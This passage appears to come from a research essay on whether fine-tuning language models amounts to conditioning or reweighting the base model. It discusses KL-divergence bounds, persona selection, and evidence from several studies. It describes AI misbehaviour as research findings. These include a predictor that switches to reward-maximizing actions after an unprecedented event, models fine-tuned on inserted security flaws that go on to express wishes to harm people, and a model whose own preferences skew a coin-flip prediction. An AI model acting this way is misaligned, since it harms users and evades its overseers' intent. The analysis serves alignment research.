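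The real advantage of conditioning is this cap, which a quantilizer or best-of-n with a small n also provides. The cap depends on the model having learned the distribution correctly. Hubinger and colleagues warn that a careless user could request a rating far above any in the training data, where the model has no examples to imitate and its output is hard to predict.

### Does staying close to human text make a model safe?

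Some supporters of conditioning also argued more broadly for staying near the pretraining distribution, because human writing contains knowledge, habits of reasoning and values that no reward model fully captures. If fine-tuning only adjusts this distribution, they said, the reward model needs to be accurate only on texts that people might plausibly write. Critics asked what safety property a model of web text has that a model of carefully chosen demonstrators lacks. They also doubted that predicting web text is a safe way to get difficult work done, because the model would have to be conditioned on something like "this plan succeeds".

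Hubinger and colleagues favour conditioning but share part of this worry. A base model has no direct information about who wrote the text it is continuing. As AI systems become better reasoners than people, conditioning on excellent reasoning makes an AI author more likely, and the model may then predict what a harmful AI would write. They also stress that developers can condition only on observations. The condition "a news report says the vaccine works" includes cases in which the report is wrong.

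Cohen and colleagues object that a base model can be most permissive in situations where caution matters most. They study an idealized predictor that gives weight to every computable hypothesis about how trusted people act. Each extra bit in a hypothesis's shortest program halves its prior weight. Every hypothesis has a variant that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event, then predicts reward-maximizing actions. If describing the switch takes 100 bits, the variant keeps at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the original's weight, because no observation before the event can distinguish the two.

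An agent can therefore behave as a reward maximizer from that event onwards, for however long it runs, with a total KL of at most 100 × ln 2, about 69 nats. At 0.02 nats per token, a model reaches 69 nats in about 3,500 tokens. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events unprecedented, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extraordinarily slowly.

Real language models aren't ideal predictors of this kind. The teacher experiment supports one part of the argument, that a simple behaviour the demonstrators would almost never show can require only a small KL divergence from the base model. As Cohen and colleagues say, it doesn't confirm that strategies with near-maximal reward are simple in general. They propose a more pessimistic base model, which gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible hypothesis gives it and assigns the leftover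 probability to requesting help from a person. If the true hypothesis is among the plausible ones and trusted people never take an action, no model with a finite KL divergence from this base will take it either. Nobody yet knows how to compute such a base model at scale.

### Post-training as the selection of a persona

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a post from Anthropic, revives the hypothesis in a form that concerns authors more than texts. It proposes that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, or personas, and that later training refines one of them, the Assistant. It also discusses a stricter view in which fine-tuning is roughly conditioning. Each training example is evidence about who is writing, and training gives more weight to the hypotheses about the writer that predicted it.

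This view predicts effects that reweighting one prompt at a time doesn't. When researchers fine-tune models to insert security flaws into code without being asked, some of the models also express a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations. Suppose a base model puts the odds that an author is malicious at 1 to 999, and that a malicious author inserts a flaw 90% of the time while an ordinary author does so 5% of the time. Each flawed example multiplies the odds by 18, so three examples raise them to about 6 to 1, and the change affects every later conversation.

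If the prompt includes a request for flawed code, both kinds of author write it equally often, and the odds stay at 1 to 999. In experiments that Marks and colleagues cite, adding such a request to the training prompts prevented the broader misbehaviour. This is good evidence that what a model infers about the author affects how it generalizes.

Other evidence comes from inside the networks. Marks and colleagues report that tools for finding interpretable features in a base model usually work on its fine-tuned version too. One feature that controls broad misbehaviour in GPT-4o also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) finds that simple classifiers detect emotion equally well from the internal states of base and instruction-tuned models, and interprets this as support for persona selection. Equal accuracy shows that the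 information was present before fine-tuning, but not that the fine-tuned model uses it in the same way.

Marks and colleagues think the strict conditioning view is somewhat too strong. In one test, they had the model complete a user's message with the result of a coin flip that decided which of two tasks the user would give an AI. One task was harmless, such as a probability puzzle, and the other was harmful. When heads meant the puzzle, Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions, it assigned much more probability to the outcome that led to the task it usually prefers. Its base model typically gave each outcome about 50%.

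A coin flip should not depend on the Assistant's preferences, and the model wasn't writing the Assistant's words. The result counts against the idea that fine-tuning changes only the description of one character in an otherwise accurate simulation. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may affect everything the model writes, or that the model may have learned to predict stories that turn out as the Assistant would prefer. The model could also have acquired preferences of its own. In ordinary text outside a dialogue, fine-tuned models still behave much like their base models. For example, given only a request for a poem about cats, Claude Opus 4.6 continued it as part of a data file.

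Fine-tuning also creates some features that the base model lacks, including features for refusals and for questions about the model's own emotions. In one study that Marks and colleagues cite, these made up less than 1% of the total, but that share doesn't measure how much they affect behaviour.

A selected persona need not match any author in the training data. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes the view that post-training assembles the Assistant from fragments of many speakers, and warns that the Assistant may inherit values nobody intended. Exact conditioning would instead choose one kind of author for each text. A combination of one author's expertise with another's values could be very rare under the base model, and producing it would then require large weights.

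More reinforcement learning could weaken the persona account. Networks trained by reinforcement learning from random starting parameters have mastered chess and Go, so training can create goal-directed behaviour without any human character to copy. Marks and colleagues expect more post-training to create more opportunities for such behaviour to arise, although they didn't find the persona model less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially. A reader commenting on the forum version, *the persona selection model*, calls the effect of scale an especially important question and points to the scenario *AI 2027*, in which training for agency begins to have a significant effect as its compute overtakes that of pretraining.

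### Tests of the substantive claim

If the weights depend only on reward, training should make all correct solutions to a problem more likely by the same factor. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) tests a version of this prediction for GRPO. It ranks sampled solutions to 800 training problems by their probability under the initial model, then checks which correct ones became more likely. Solutions that were already likely gained probability more often than rare ones, a pattern the paper calls rank bias. The substantive claim therefore fails for this training run, even on the problems used for training. Plain gradient ascent produces an error in the same direction in the four-answer example.

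*Echo Chamber* (2025) runs a similar test on style. It pretrains models from scratch on known mixtures of data sets, each with a recognizable format, and then applies reinforcement learning. The models consistently converge on the format of one data set, usually the one in which the base model was most accurate.

Reweighting by correctness would not make a model converge almost entirely on one format. Suppose a base model uses one format 60% of the time with 20% accuracy, and a second format 40% of the time with 45% accuracy. Correct answers then have probability 0.12 in the first format and 0.18 in the second. If a perfect filter kept only the correct answers, 60% of them would be in the second format, and a verifier tilt could never exceed that share. Near-total convergence therefore means that training changed the model well beyond what filtering can do. The chosen format did come from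 pretraining, so the result supports the idea of selection in a loose sense, but it contradicts the claim that the fine-tuned model is an exact reweighting of the base model by correctness.

Researchers could measure the discrepancy by splitting the KL into the part that reward explains and the part that it doesn't. With a verifier, this takes only the two models' pass rates on a prompt and the average log ratio of their probabilities over samples from the fine-tuned model. If training raises the pass rate from 50% to 90%, that change accounts for 0.37 nats. If the total KL is 10 nats, the other 9.63 come from shifts in probability among equally rewarded answers. Much of that could be harmless rewording, so a control model trained on an irrelevant reward would help show how much drift occurs anyway. Neither *Rewarding the Unlikely* nor *Echo Chamber* reports this split in the results described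 here, but measuring it would take only open models and ordinary sampling.

With graded rewards, a plot of ln(m/p) against reward would distinguish several kinds of reweighting. An exact tilt gives a straight line with slope 1/β, and best-of-n gives a curve whose height depends only on the reward's rank. If completions with the same reward had different values of ln(m/p), that would show that something other than reward had influenced the reweighting.

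The premise about new prompts needs a different test. A researcher could filter base-model samples on prompts absent from the fine-tuning data, then check whether a classifier can distinguish the filtered samples from fine-tuned samples with the same rewards. The coin-flip experiment is a narrow test of this kind, and the fine-tuned model failed it. A broader test would use many kinds of prompt and several values of the KL penalty coefficient β, to find out whether models trained with a larger β stay closer to the conditioned base model outside their training data.
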